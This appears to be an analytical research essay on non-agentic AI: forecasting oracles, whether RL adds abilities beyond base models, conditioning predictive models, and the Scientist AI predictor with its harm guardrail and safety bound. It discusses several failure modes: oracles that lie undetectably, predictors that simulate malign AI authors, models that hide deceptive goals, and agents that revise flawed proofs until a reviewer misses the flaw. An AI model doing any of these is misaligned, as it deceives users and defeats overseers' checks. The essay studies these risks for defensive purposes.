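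Branwen's economic reason depends on how quickly the user has to act. FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's estimate differs from the price. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of Mantic, another forecasting company, says that customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions and that the most advanced models can pose their own questions. Suppose a trader writes a program that asks an oracle for the chance of each event, buys whenever the estimate is well above the price, and then asks about the next event. The oracle still only answers questions, but together with the program it trades for profit without a person approving each trade. Restricting the model to answers doesn't prevent this, so a builder who wants the restriction to last has to control what customers connect to the model.

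Karnofsky's case is stronger where decisions are slow and important. A government choosing which medical research to fund loses nothing by having an official read the forecast first. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars, so it is valuable even if a person makes every decision. But people making such decisions mostly need to know what would happen under each option, and AI forecasters have been weaker at these conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

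### What a restriction to answers still buys

The main benefit of a question-answering system is that a mistake is only a wrong answer until somebody acts on it. For example, a forecasting system reads many web pages, and anyone with money on the outcome has a reason to plant a false one. If the false page misleads the system, it returns a bad probability, which the user can compare with other forecasts. An agent with access to a bank account might place a bet using that probability before anyone could check it.

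This holds only if the builder restricts the tools inside the system as well as its output. A model with an ordinary web browser can fill in forms and send messages while it researches an answer. It is safer to give the model a closed environment for running code and tools that can only fetch pages. Even then, the outside company that receives the search queries can learn something about what the user is asking.

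The form of the answer matters too. A whole-number percentage has 101 possible values, less than seven bits of information, so it leaves very little room for manipulation, while a written explanation leaves much more. Users often have good reason to want the explanation, but they may not be able to check it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Zheng and colleagues likewise warn that a system can write in minutes a 20-page proof that takes an expert days to verify. Having models review one another only partly solves this problem. In the co-mathematician, agents that couldn't repair a flawed argument sometimes kept revising it until the reviewing agent no longer noticed the flaw.

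Forecasts can eventually be checked against events. A system that consistently skewed its estimates would get a worse Brier score, and calibration could correct much of the bias. But a single well-chosen lie would barely change the average score. Suppose a model believes that an event has a 90 per cent chance, reports 10 per cent, and the event happens. The score on that question is 0.81 instead of 0.01, which raises the average over 1,000 questions by 0.0008. The gap in average score between Alur and colleagues' system and the superforecasters was four times as large and still not statistically significant. A good record is therefore a reason to trust an oracle on routine questions, but for a decision that can't be reversed, the user needs evidence that doesn't come from the same model.

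## Measuring how much capability survives without agentic training

The forecasting systems above run on models that had already been post-trained. A builder who wants a strictly non-agentic system, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, would have to start from the base model and give up whatever its developer added afterwards. How much capability this loses depends on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or mostly makes it use the ones it already has.

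### Many attempts at one problem

Researchers study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. So a model that nearly always fails on a single attempt may still be able to produce the answer.

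Sampling many answers helps only if there is a way to identify a right one. For a programming task, a builder can run all 128 programs against a set of tests and keep one that passes. There is no such test for advice to a patient, so the builder can't tell which two or three of the 128 answers are right.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Average scores over a benchmark rise more slowly, because the model has almost no chance of solving some of the problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the base model Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The model solved 10.3 per cent of them at the first attempt and 61.6 per cent within 256 attempts. It would have solved practically all of them within 256 attempts if its chance on every problem had been 10.3 per cent per attempt.

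### When base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. It used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The table shows the percentage of 821 competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved over the course of training.

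| Version | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on the first attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve with repeated attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find, and narrows the range of solutions it explores. On another test, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

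The base model's lead was often smaller, and sometimes the trained model led instead. On MATH500, an easier test, models trained with each of the six algorithms scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts. The coding and visual tests started from models that already had some post-training, so only the mathematics results use true base models for comparison.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. For five of six hard AIME problems that the base model had solved, at least one response used sound reasoning. The sample is small, but it makes guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the base models' success.

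Later studies of small models mostly found the same. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that their base and trained models scored almost the same with 256 attempts, at 61.6 and 61.4 per cent.

To test how much the training had changed, they also had the base model write each answer but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models preferred different ones. This replaced about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90 per cent of the gain in first-attempt success. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35 per cent of the gain. But a simple rule that inserted "Wait" at likely places, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking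 itself, cut the success rate from 10 to 4.5 per cent. The training seems to have taught the model when to check its work, which a builder can't easily copy with a rule.

### Problems that the base model can't solve

Other experiments have found abilities after training that the starting model didn't appear to have. ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known challenge to Yue and colleagues. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), it expanded what a model could solve among puzzles that the base model did badly on. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports that another model solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts, but solved all of them after training in stages. That model had already had instruction training, so the result concerns what reinforcement learning can add to such a model rather than to a true base model. *How New Reasoning Strategies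 Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) did start from a pretrained model. On the hardest problems, that model had no practical chance of reaching a complete solution even in 1,024 attempts, while the trained version reliably reached solutions within 16.

The way the training works helps explain the disagreement. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns credit according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. When each attempt has a 2% chance of success, about 15% of groups of eight contain a success, but when the chance is 0.01%, fewer than one in a thousand do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training therefore cannot teach the model to solve the problems that most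 need new reasoning. Training in stages can avoid this, because the model first learns from easier problems that it sometimes solves.

Success isn't guaranteed even then. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested models on problems that their base models had failed, and found that after reinforcement learning they could solve only a modest share within 1,024 attempts. Still, frontier companies have good reason to use longer, better-staged training, so a builder shouldn't assume from Yue and colleagues' results that a current base model can do everything its finished version can.

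### Reasoning without an answer-checker

Even if the base model can reach the same answers, the builder still has to find them. Zhang and colleagues' results show how much this depends on having a checker. The table shows their figures averaged over four years of AIME.

| How the system answers | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.0% | 19.3% |
| Most common answer among 16 attempts | 16.7% | 25.8% |
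| Any of 16 attempts correct, with a perfect checker | 30.0% | 40.0% |

In a larger run, four base-model attempts with a perfect checker did slightly better than one attempt by the trained model. Without a checker, even a vote among 16 base-model attempts did worse than the trained model's single answer. The drop from 19.3 to 10.0 per cent gives a retained share r of 0.28 on METR's curve, again with a slope of 0.6. This is equivalent to a delay of 7.4 months if the frontier doubles every four months.

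Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a way to get better answers from a base model without a checker or any training. Their method, power sampling, favours whole answers that the model itself considers likely. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives to an answer x, the method aims to sample in proportion to:

p(x)^α, with α = 4

Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 40 per cent, and another leads to three answers with 20 per cent each. An ordinary model chooses the second opening 60 per cent of the time. The method raises each answer's probability to the fourth power, which gives the first opening a weight of 0.0256 and the second a total of 0.0048, so it chooses the first far more often. Lowering the model's temperature, the usual way to make its choices less random, would make it choose the second opening even more often, because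 temperature sharpens the probabilities one token at a time.

Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible answer, so the method approximates them. It writes a draft, picks a random point, rewrites everything after that point and compares the two versions. It always keeps the new version if it scores better under the weighting, and sometimes keeps it even if it scores worse, to avoid getting stuck. It repeats this ten times for each block of 192 tokens.

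The table gives Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last two columns convert the mathematics scores with METR's curve, treating the trained model as the frontier.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | Retained share (r), mathematics | Equivalent delay (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 0.11 | 12.6 months |
| Lower temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 0.44 | 4.8 months |
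| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 0.71 | 2.0 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 1 | none |

Most of the improvement over the base model came from lowering the temperature, which requires no extra compute. The win over the trained model on programming is also less impressive than it looks, because that model was trained only on mathematics.

Power sampling stopped helping on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues gave it the same limit on answer length as the trained model. With Qwen3-4B, it solved 9.6 per cent of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 10.0 per cent for ordinary sampling and 23.1 per cent for the trained model. On AIME problems, it also raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12 to 22 per cent. A base model's confidence is apparently a good guide to the right answer only on problems of moderate difficulty.

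The method used about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. If prices halve every six months, that would put a design using it 19 months behind on price. Faster versions are appearing. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of up to 12.6 times by concentrating the rewriting where the model is least certain. Both rely on the same likelihood as the original method, so neither fixes problems where the most likely answer is wrong.

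### Long work with tools

Yue and colleagues suggested that training over many turns, with feedback from an environment, might teach models something new, and early evidence supports this. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of times an agent could use its tools. With tools, the trained agent's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what happened in mathematics. The improvement came mostly from how the agent used the information it found, and less from what it searched for. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

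A calculation shows why repeated sampling is a poor substitute for training on long tasks. Suppose a base model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, a trained model gets it right 98 per cent of the time, and any mistake makes the whole task fail.

| Steps in the task | Base model succeeds | Base attempts needed for an even chance | Trained model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 2 | 82% |
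| 50 | 0.5% | 134 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 26,000 | 13% |
| 200 | 0.00000007% | about a billion | 1.8% |

Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the true numbers should be less extreme. But many real tasks don't allow a second attempt. An agent that emails the wrong customer, for example, can't take the message back. If a builder can check every step before going on, however, the base model needs only 1.1 attempts per step on average, or about 222 for a 200-step task.

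Developers' reports give some idea of the loss at a larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its open-weight models, reports that reinforcement learning raised scores on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and from 48.7 to 65.7 for the smaller Flash model. On METR's curve, a builder who used the models without this training would keep an r of 0.35 with Pro and 0.31 with Flash, a delay of six to seven months. The starting models had probably already been through other post-training, since a plain base model would struggle to follow the instructions, so going back to the base model would likely lose more.

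### What a model loses by learning to act

Training a model to act can make it worse at predicting. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained on human preferences. It measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next. The preference-trained models did worse on web pages, research papers and news, and even on conversations with AI assistants, the kind of text their later training focused on.

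Li and colleagues think that acting requires a model to make its own future predictable. When they sampled 100 answers to the same prompt, the trained models used the same phrases in the same order across answers, as though following an outline. About a quarter of the answers shared a string as long as a sentence. A model that follows an outline can write a coherent essay, but it will predict too little variety in how other people might have written it.

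This matters to a builder who is considering training a finished model back into a predictor. Li and colleagues tried a version of this by training base models and post-trained models further on the target texts, and the base models still predicted better. Those models are now old, and the companies that made them weren't trying to preserve prediction, so the loss may be avoidable. Predicting text also differs from predicting events, and the best AI forecasters all use post-trained models.

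Further training can also damage abilities unrelated to its purpose. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven finished models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical material and tested them on 28 benchmarks. They counted both lost knowledge and harmful changes in habits and reliability as forgetting. Because the models already followed instructions before this training, the results describe the effect of retraining a finished model, not the gap between a base model and its successor.

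The training method mattered a lot. In a matched comparison, imitating example answers lowered scores by an average of 12.7 per cent, while direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, lowered them by 2.7 per cent. Multilingual performance was especially fragile, falling by up to 29 per cent in Llama models. Gemma models became much more likely to refuse requests that left out some details. Ordinary knowledge tests can miss these changes. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4 per cent on a broad knowledge test but lost 16.4 per cent on multilingual tests.

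Thede and colleagues found no general remedy. Limiting how much training could change the model reduced both forgetting and learning. Some of the same researchers have since reported much better results. The Frontier AI Research Lab, run by Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London, says it nearly eliminated forgetting when it retrained two large Qwen models, with mild losses only in coding. The work took three months from the first experiments to the finished models, and the final training run cost under $450,000 in computing. These are the lab's own figures, and they suggest that a small team could retrain a new open-weight model with a delay L of about three months.

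### Whether the loss grows

Suppose a fraction s of each frontier doubling comes from better pretraining and the rest from post-training. A system that uses only the base model gains s doublings for every one the frontier gains, so its equivalent delay D grows by 1 − s months each month. If s is one half, the system falls six months further behind each year, just as a rival paradigm would if it progressed at half the frontier's speed.

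Nobody has a good estimate of s for frontier models. Thede and colleagues call post-training the primary driver of recent gains, but they cite this as background and don't measure it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculated how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. InstructGPT's actual share in 2022 was under 2 per cent. This suggests that s is falling, but the models in the calculation are tiny by current standards, and a stage's share of the computing needn't match its share of the progress.

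Base models' test scores are a poor way to fill the gap. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best scores of post-trained models rise steadily with pretraining compute, while base models' scores often go up and down. This may be partly because base models are hard to test. *No Second Run* (2026) shows that a base model's score can depend heavily on whether the prompt includes worked examples, and recommends taking the best result over several formats. Yue and colleagues left out worked examples, so their base models' first-attempt scores are probably too low. *No Second Run* also measures how quickly each base model improves as post-training data increases. A builder would learn more about a new model from that rate than from its raw score.

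The value of s probably differs by type of task. For predicting text, it should be close to 1, because a base model may do as well as its post-trained version or even better. Anyone building a forecasting system should still test this on real events, since forecasting them can also require searching for news, a skill that post-training improves.

When answers can be checked, a builder can recover much of the lost reasoning ability by using more computing. If four attempts by the base model match one by the trained model, and the price of an attempt halves every six months, the design is a year behind on price, because four attempts will cost in a year what one costs today. That lag is acceptable for a valuable proof or a short program, and it gets worse only if later training lets a model reach answers that the base model never produces.

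Skipping agentic training reduces capability most on long tasks that use tools. This loss is also the most likely to grow, because small differences in reliability compound over more steps as tasks get longer. A builder who rules out agentic training will probably fall behind on this work unless people or software can check it in short pieces.

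## Training a non-agentic predictor, from a pretrained model or from scratch

A base model is already a predictor, because it is trained only to predict text. A builder who wants a system without goals of its own could keep a frontier base model unchanged and choose carefully what it predicts. The builder could instead train a new predictor from random parameters, with rewritten data and a different objective. This gives up the frontier model's capability, but proponents argue that the new predictor would be much less likely to have hidden goals.

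### Choosing what a pretrained model predicts

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a large pretrained model has learned how the world works and how events in it lead to text on the internet. The paper compares the process that collects the training text to a camera. Given a prompt, the model infers what sort of world would put those words in front of the camera, then predicts what the camera would show next. Prompting is therefore conditioning in the sense used in probability theory, since the user supplies an observation and the model predicts what is likely to accompany it.

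When GPT-3.5 was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of what most documents with that title would contain. When the title also included "ARC Technical Report", a reference to an alignment research group, the model wrote a report that was at least presented as a solution.

Hubinger and colleagues propose using prompts or fine-tuning to make a model predict the work that very capable people would produce in good conditions, without AI. A user might describe the start of a research project and ask for the report that the researchers publish a year later. If the training text included dates and web addresses, the user could also specify a trustworthy source. But the user can condition only on what the data collection process could record. For example, a prompt can specify that a respected journal published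 a proof, but it can't guarantee that the proof is correct.

The case that careful conditioning is competitive depends on pretraining supplying most of a model's abilities. Developers in 2023 spent the vast majority of their computing on pretraining, and Hubinger and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning mostly directs existing abilities. If so, careful conditioning is a variation on what developers already do, and each better base model quickly gives the builder a better predictor. The guess is weaker now that reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training and seems to add abilities on long tasks with tools. Fine-tuning may also turn a model into something other than a predictor, and then none of the paper's safety measures would apply. A builder who can get only finished models can't be sure whether they are still predictors.

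Even with a true predictor, the method can do only what some group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, for which the paper suggests five years. Five years of one person's work is about 10,000 hours. If the frontier's time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months, it will pass 10,000 hours after about 39 months, in the spring of 2029. If the limit is ten people's work, the frontier would pass it 13 months later. Once the frontier passes the limit, the equivalent delay D would grow by a month every month. The method is already far behind in chess, where computers have long played better than any person.

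The method could fall behind sooner on reasoning. A model that reasons step by step has to predict a human reasoner at every step, or its reasoning may stop being that of a trustworthy person. But a person's way of dividing up a problem may not be the best way for the model. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious problem. They suggest having the model predict people whose strengths resemble its own, but that makes it more likely to predict an AI instead.

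### When the likeliest author is an AI

The main danger in the paper is that the model will predict what an AI would write. When GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI, it credited the article to "an AI writer" at the end. Text from an unknown AI could be much less safe than text from even an unusual person. The problem gets worse over time, because AIs write more of the internet each year and become the most likely authors of any outstanding work.

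Better answers are riskier for the same reason. Suppose a model assigns a 0.001 per cent probability to a malign AI having written the requested document to manipulate its readers, whatever the document is. The risk is then higher for documents that people are less likely to have written. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Requested document | Chance that people write it | Chance that the author is the malign AI, given that the document exists |
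|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research paper | 10% | 0.01% |
| Major advance | 0.1% | 1% |
| Complete solution to a famous problem | 0.001% | 50% |

The predictor can cause this harm without being superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should trust. They also point out that predicting the future is fairly safe if dangerous AIs are unlikely to exist, but dangerous if such AIs are likely, so careless use of the method works only in a world that would have been safe without it.

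A builder could reduce the danger by removing AI-written text from the training data, but that requires a new pretraining run. With an existing base model, they can only make modest requests and specify human authors. A model might also assign significant probability to its data coming from a simulation. Prompting seems unable to fix this, because any observation in the prompt could also occur in the simulation. Hubinger and colleagues think that ruling out this problem will probably require tools for inspecting a model's internal workings.

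All of this assumes that the model really is a predictor. It could instead have another goal and predict text well during training only because that serves the goal. Hubinger and colleagues consider this less likely for pretraining than for other kinds of training. Once a model has learned how the world works, it needs very little extra information to represent the goal of predicting text, whereas a goal like satisfying human preferences takes a lot of information to specify. A deceptive goal is therefore not much simpler than the goal of prediction. This argument is about what training tends to produce, and nobody can yet confirm it by looking inside a frontier model.

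### Separating facts from claims

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing Scientist AI around a component called the Predictor, which is meant to take a statement and return the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05. A base language model instead predicts which words someone would write next, so it can assign a very high probability to a falsehood that many people repeat.

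*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the design formally. Before training, software rewrites all the data into two kinds of statement, a step called contextualization. Direct measurements, the results of running programs and proven theorems become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For instance, the data include the true statement that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but do not present the claim itself as fact.

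Training also makes the Predictor estimate whether each reported claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. If a hundred laboratories report that a compound dissolves in water, one fact about the compound explains all the reports, whereas explaining them by the laboratories' motives would require a separate account for each. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor the simpler explanation in most cases, so that the Predictor learns about the world as well as about what people say, but they list this as an assumption to test. A harder case would be a hundred reports that all copied one mistaken source, because the mistake is also a simple explanation.

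Sorting the data takes judgement too. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a fact. The July paper classes communicated scientific theories as claims, but lets the designers class some scientific statements as facts. The choice matters because the Predictor has to accept anything recorded as a fact.

### Training without regard to consequences

The Predictor's training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfect reasoner would give to a statement after seeing all the data:

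P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement, x is the context of the question, D_n is the set of n records, and P_0 is the set of probabilities assigned before seeing any data. The training loss, J, is zero only if the Predictor matches P_n on every question. No real computer could achieve an exact match, so training can only approach one.

Accuracy alone wouldn't rule out hidden goals. In LawZero's example, a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the team's results correctly can predict a loss and then play badly. To remove this incentive, the design requires consequence-invariance: training never rewards or penalises the Predictor for the effects of its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning from real-world results. The developer also can't choose between versions of the Predictor by how accurate their forecasts proved after release, but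 can add those outcomes to the data for a later training run, where they count as evidence like any other.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The Predictor forecasts each move, and its forecast influences that move. A Predictor could use this influence to push the number towards 5 from wherever it is. Swapping up and down would turn that into a push towards −5, so a Predictor that treats the two directions alike can't favour 5. But it could still push the number towards zero, which stays the same when up and down are swapped. The protection therefore covers only outcomes that have an equally likely mirror image, and the paper doesn't analyse how many real harms have one.

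Some forecasts change the outcome they predict. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 10 per cent plus half the chance the system announces. If the system announces 10 per cent, the chance becomes 15 per cent. Only an announcement of 20 per cent remains correct once people have heard it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper on Scientist AI by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, suggested avoiding such effects by asking about an imaginary world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. The July version lets the Predictor forecast the effects of its own answers and uses ordinary software to find an announcement that remains correct.

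More than one prediction may prove accurate if announced. For example, a calm announcement about a bank might keep it safe and an alarming one might ruin it, so either would prove accurate. One of them has to be chosen, and the choice affects the world. The design makes this choice in the scaffold, using a rule that people can read and that can favour the announcement with the lower risk of harm.

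### Withholding a dangerous answer

The scaffold also decides whether to release an answer at all. For each question, the Predictor estimates the chance of a harmful event H if the system releases the answer, and the chance if it releases nothing. The difference in log-odds between the two is:

Δ = log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the chance of harm with the answer and p₀ the chance without it. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system returns the word "noprediction".

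In LawZero's example, a user submits the claim that following steps X, Y and Z would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55 per cent. It also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. LawZero doesn't give the risk of harm without an answer, but if it were 1 per cent, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and Δ would be 3.7, far above any sensible threshold.

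The result depends heavily on that baseline. If the user already had everything they needed and the risk without an answer were 29 per cent, Δ would be 0.05. A system with α = 0.1 would then release the answer, even though the chance of a poisoning is 30 per cent. The rule measures how much the answer adds to the risk, so a designer who also wants to refuse people who are already dangerous needs another rule.

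Small risks can also add up. Suppose a user splits a dangerous project into 20 questions, each with a Δ of 0.09. If the effects add, the chance of harm rises from 1 per cent to nearly 6 per cent, even though no answer reaches the threshold. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, on the total risk from all of the system's answers. They leave open how to keep the total under the limit.

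The 2025 paper proposes using Scientist AI to help scientists, to help researchers build more capable AI safely, and as a guardrail on ordinary AI agents. As a guardrail, the Predictor would apply the same test to the agent's actions. A builder could then use a frontier model as the agent and Scientist AI only to check what it does. The builder would still have to keep up with the frontier, though. Bengio argued in 2025 that a guardrail needs to be as smart as the agent it watches. A guardrail that is a year out of date may approve a plan whose danger it can't recognise, which is a more serious failure than the somewhat worse forecasts a scientist would get from an equally old Predictor.

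Bengio's requirement may be too strict where checking is much easier than doing. For example, anyone with a computer can confirm the factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, even if nobody knows how to find them. An agent's disguised harmful plan is harder to check, because the guardrail has to predict the plan's consequences. The agent could make this easier by explaining each step, provided that the guardrail treats the explanation as a claim rather than a fact.

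### The probability of a dangerous predictor

The paper's main theorem concerns a Predictor that training has left imperfect. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

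The paper defines both terms by sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the ideal answers. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at the start of training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R_shell is at most one in a billion and C_bad is at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

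In each band, the dangerous share before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. Averaging over the bands proves the result. The strength of the guarantee depends on how small these two numbers are, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either of them directly.

They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each, and its guardrail has to wrongly approve all 10,000 messages. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

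The paper assumes independence only as an illustration, but its conclusion is extremely sensitive to that assumption. If a single bias caused all 10,000 mistakes, such as a tendency to rate friendly messages as harmless, the dangerous share would be one in a hundred. Neural networks tend to apply what they learn to similar cases, so shared causes are more plausible than 10,000 independent mistakes. The argument needs some reason to think that an untrained Predictor rarely has such a bias in a harmful direction.

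The paper argues that C_bad should be small because no training signal favours harm. Dangerous Predictors could become more common only if danger happened to correlate with something that training does favour. This argument is reasonable for a plan that requires long deception, but less convincing for a bias that also makes a Predictor more accurate on most questions, since training would favour that bias regardless of its consequences.

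Testing can refute the claim more easily than confirm it. Researchers could search among Predictors with similar loss, and finding many dangerous ones would show that R_shell isn't small. Finding none would prove little if only one in a billion were dangerous. Untrained networks almost never have loss as low as a well-trained one, so ordinary sampling would rarely reach the low-loss bands that matter most. The paper suggests borrowing methods from statistical physics to reach them.

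### Starting from a pretrained model

A builder could save most of the cost of Scientist AI by starting from a frontier base model and retraining it on the rewritten data. In 2025, Bengio spoke of starting from open-source models. The July paper, however, specifies that in the finished design the Predictor "is not initialized from a pre-trained LLM". The reason it gives is that the Predictor should remain uncertain where the data don't establish what a factual statement means. It adds that experiments starting from a pretrained model could still provide evidence about how the approach compares with ordinary models in safety and accuracy.

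The paper doesn't analyse how starting from a pretrained model would affect the theorem, but we can work it out from the definitions. The inequality would still hold, because its proof doesn't rely on random parameters. However, R_shell would be measured over Predictors that are all close copies of one pretrained model, with its knowledge and habits, rather than over a wide variety of untrained networks.

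The argument about coincidence then no longer applies. A pretrained model has learned from text by people who flatter, conceal and protect themselves, and a habit like these can produce thousands of coordinated mistakes. If the model had such a habit, nearly all of the starting Predictors might share it, and R_shell could be close to 1, whereas without one it might be close to zero. A builder would have to test the particular model to find out, and the theorem was supposed to make such testing less necessary.

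An appendix to the paper gives a more detailed bound, and one of its terms covers this case. For each loss band, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most:

exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ)

The last term, dΨ, expresses how rare dangerous Predictors would be if the starting Predictors were spread evenly over the band. N counts the patterns of mistakes that could cause the harm, and K measures how far training accidentally favours them. K_μ, the initialization distortion, measures how much more often dangerous Predictors occur in the actual starting set than in an even spread. For random parameters, K_μ could be zero or even help, since an untrained network that outputs probabilities close to 50 per cent is unlikely to rate a dangerous action as almost certainly safe.

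In the chatbot example, K_μ could be almost as large as dΨ. If the mistakes are treated as independent, dΨ is the natural logarithm of 10^20,000, or about 46,052. But suppose that one pretrained model in a thousand has a habit that produces all of the mistakes together, and that a builder picks a model without knowing whether it has the habit. K_μ is then about 46,045, which cancels nearly all of dΨ and weakens the bound to one in a thousand, before allowing for anything that training adds.

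A builder might try to preserve the argument by counting pretraining as part of training. The starting Predictors would then be random networks again and R_shell would keep its original value, but C_bad would have to cover everything pretraining did, including imitating people with goals. Pretraining also breaks the rule that the Predictor learns only from rewritten data. A finished commercial model would break the rule on consequences too, because its developer rewarded it for how its answers affected human raters.

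Enough retraining might remove the inherited habits. The loss has only one minimum, so a Predictor that reached it would give the same answers whatever its starting point. No practical run will get that far, and builders use a pretrained model to shorten the run, so more of the original model probably remains. Starting from a pretrained model could still produce a useful and fairly safe predictor, but the evidence for its safety would have to come from tests, not from this theorem.

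Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor trained from scratch could use the same architecture, source data and compute as an ordinary language model and predict text equally well. If that is right, and a sponsor paid for each new run at the frontier's scale, the Predictor would stop falling further behind the frontier. If each run took a year to fund, prepare and complete, and the frontier's time horizon doubled every four months, the Predictor would have one eighth of that time horizon. It would still miss any progress that came from agentic training. If its funding grew more slowly than the frontier companies' budgets, Scientist AI would fall behind like any other rival paradigm.

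### Using a language model to rewrite the data

Even a Predictor with random starting parameters could inherit flaws through its data. People can't rewrite a large part of the internet by hand, so the design needs an automatic process to do it. The July paper lists what that process has to achieve but gives no algorithm. The obvious tool is an existing language model, which could read each page and record who claimed what. The paper doesn't discuss what that model would pass on to the Predictor, so the rest of this argument is an inference from the design.

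No parameters would pass from the language model to the Predictor, and training on claims attributed to a speaker should not lead it to copy that speaker's goals. Errors in sorting claims from facts would matter more. If the language model mislabeled one record in 10,000 as a fact, a collection of 10 billion records would contain a million such errors. In the mathematics, a recorded fact has a probability of 1, which no contrary evidence can lower. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors and suggest checks on data quality and more cautious answers.

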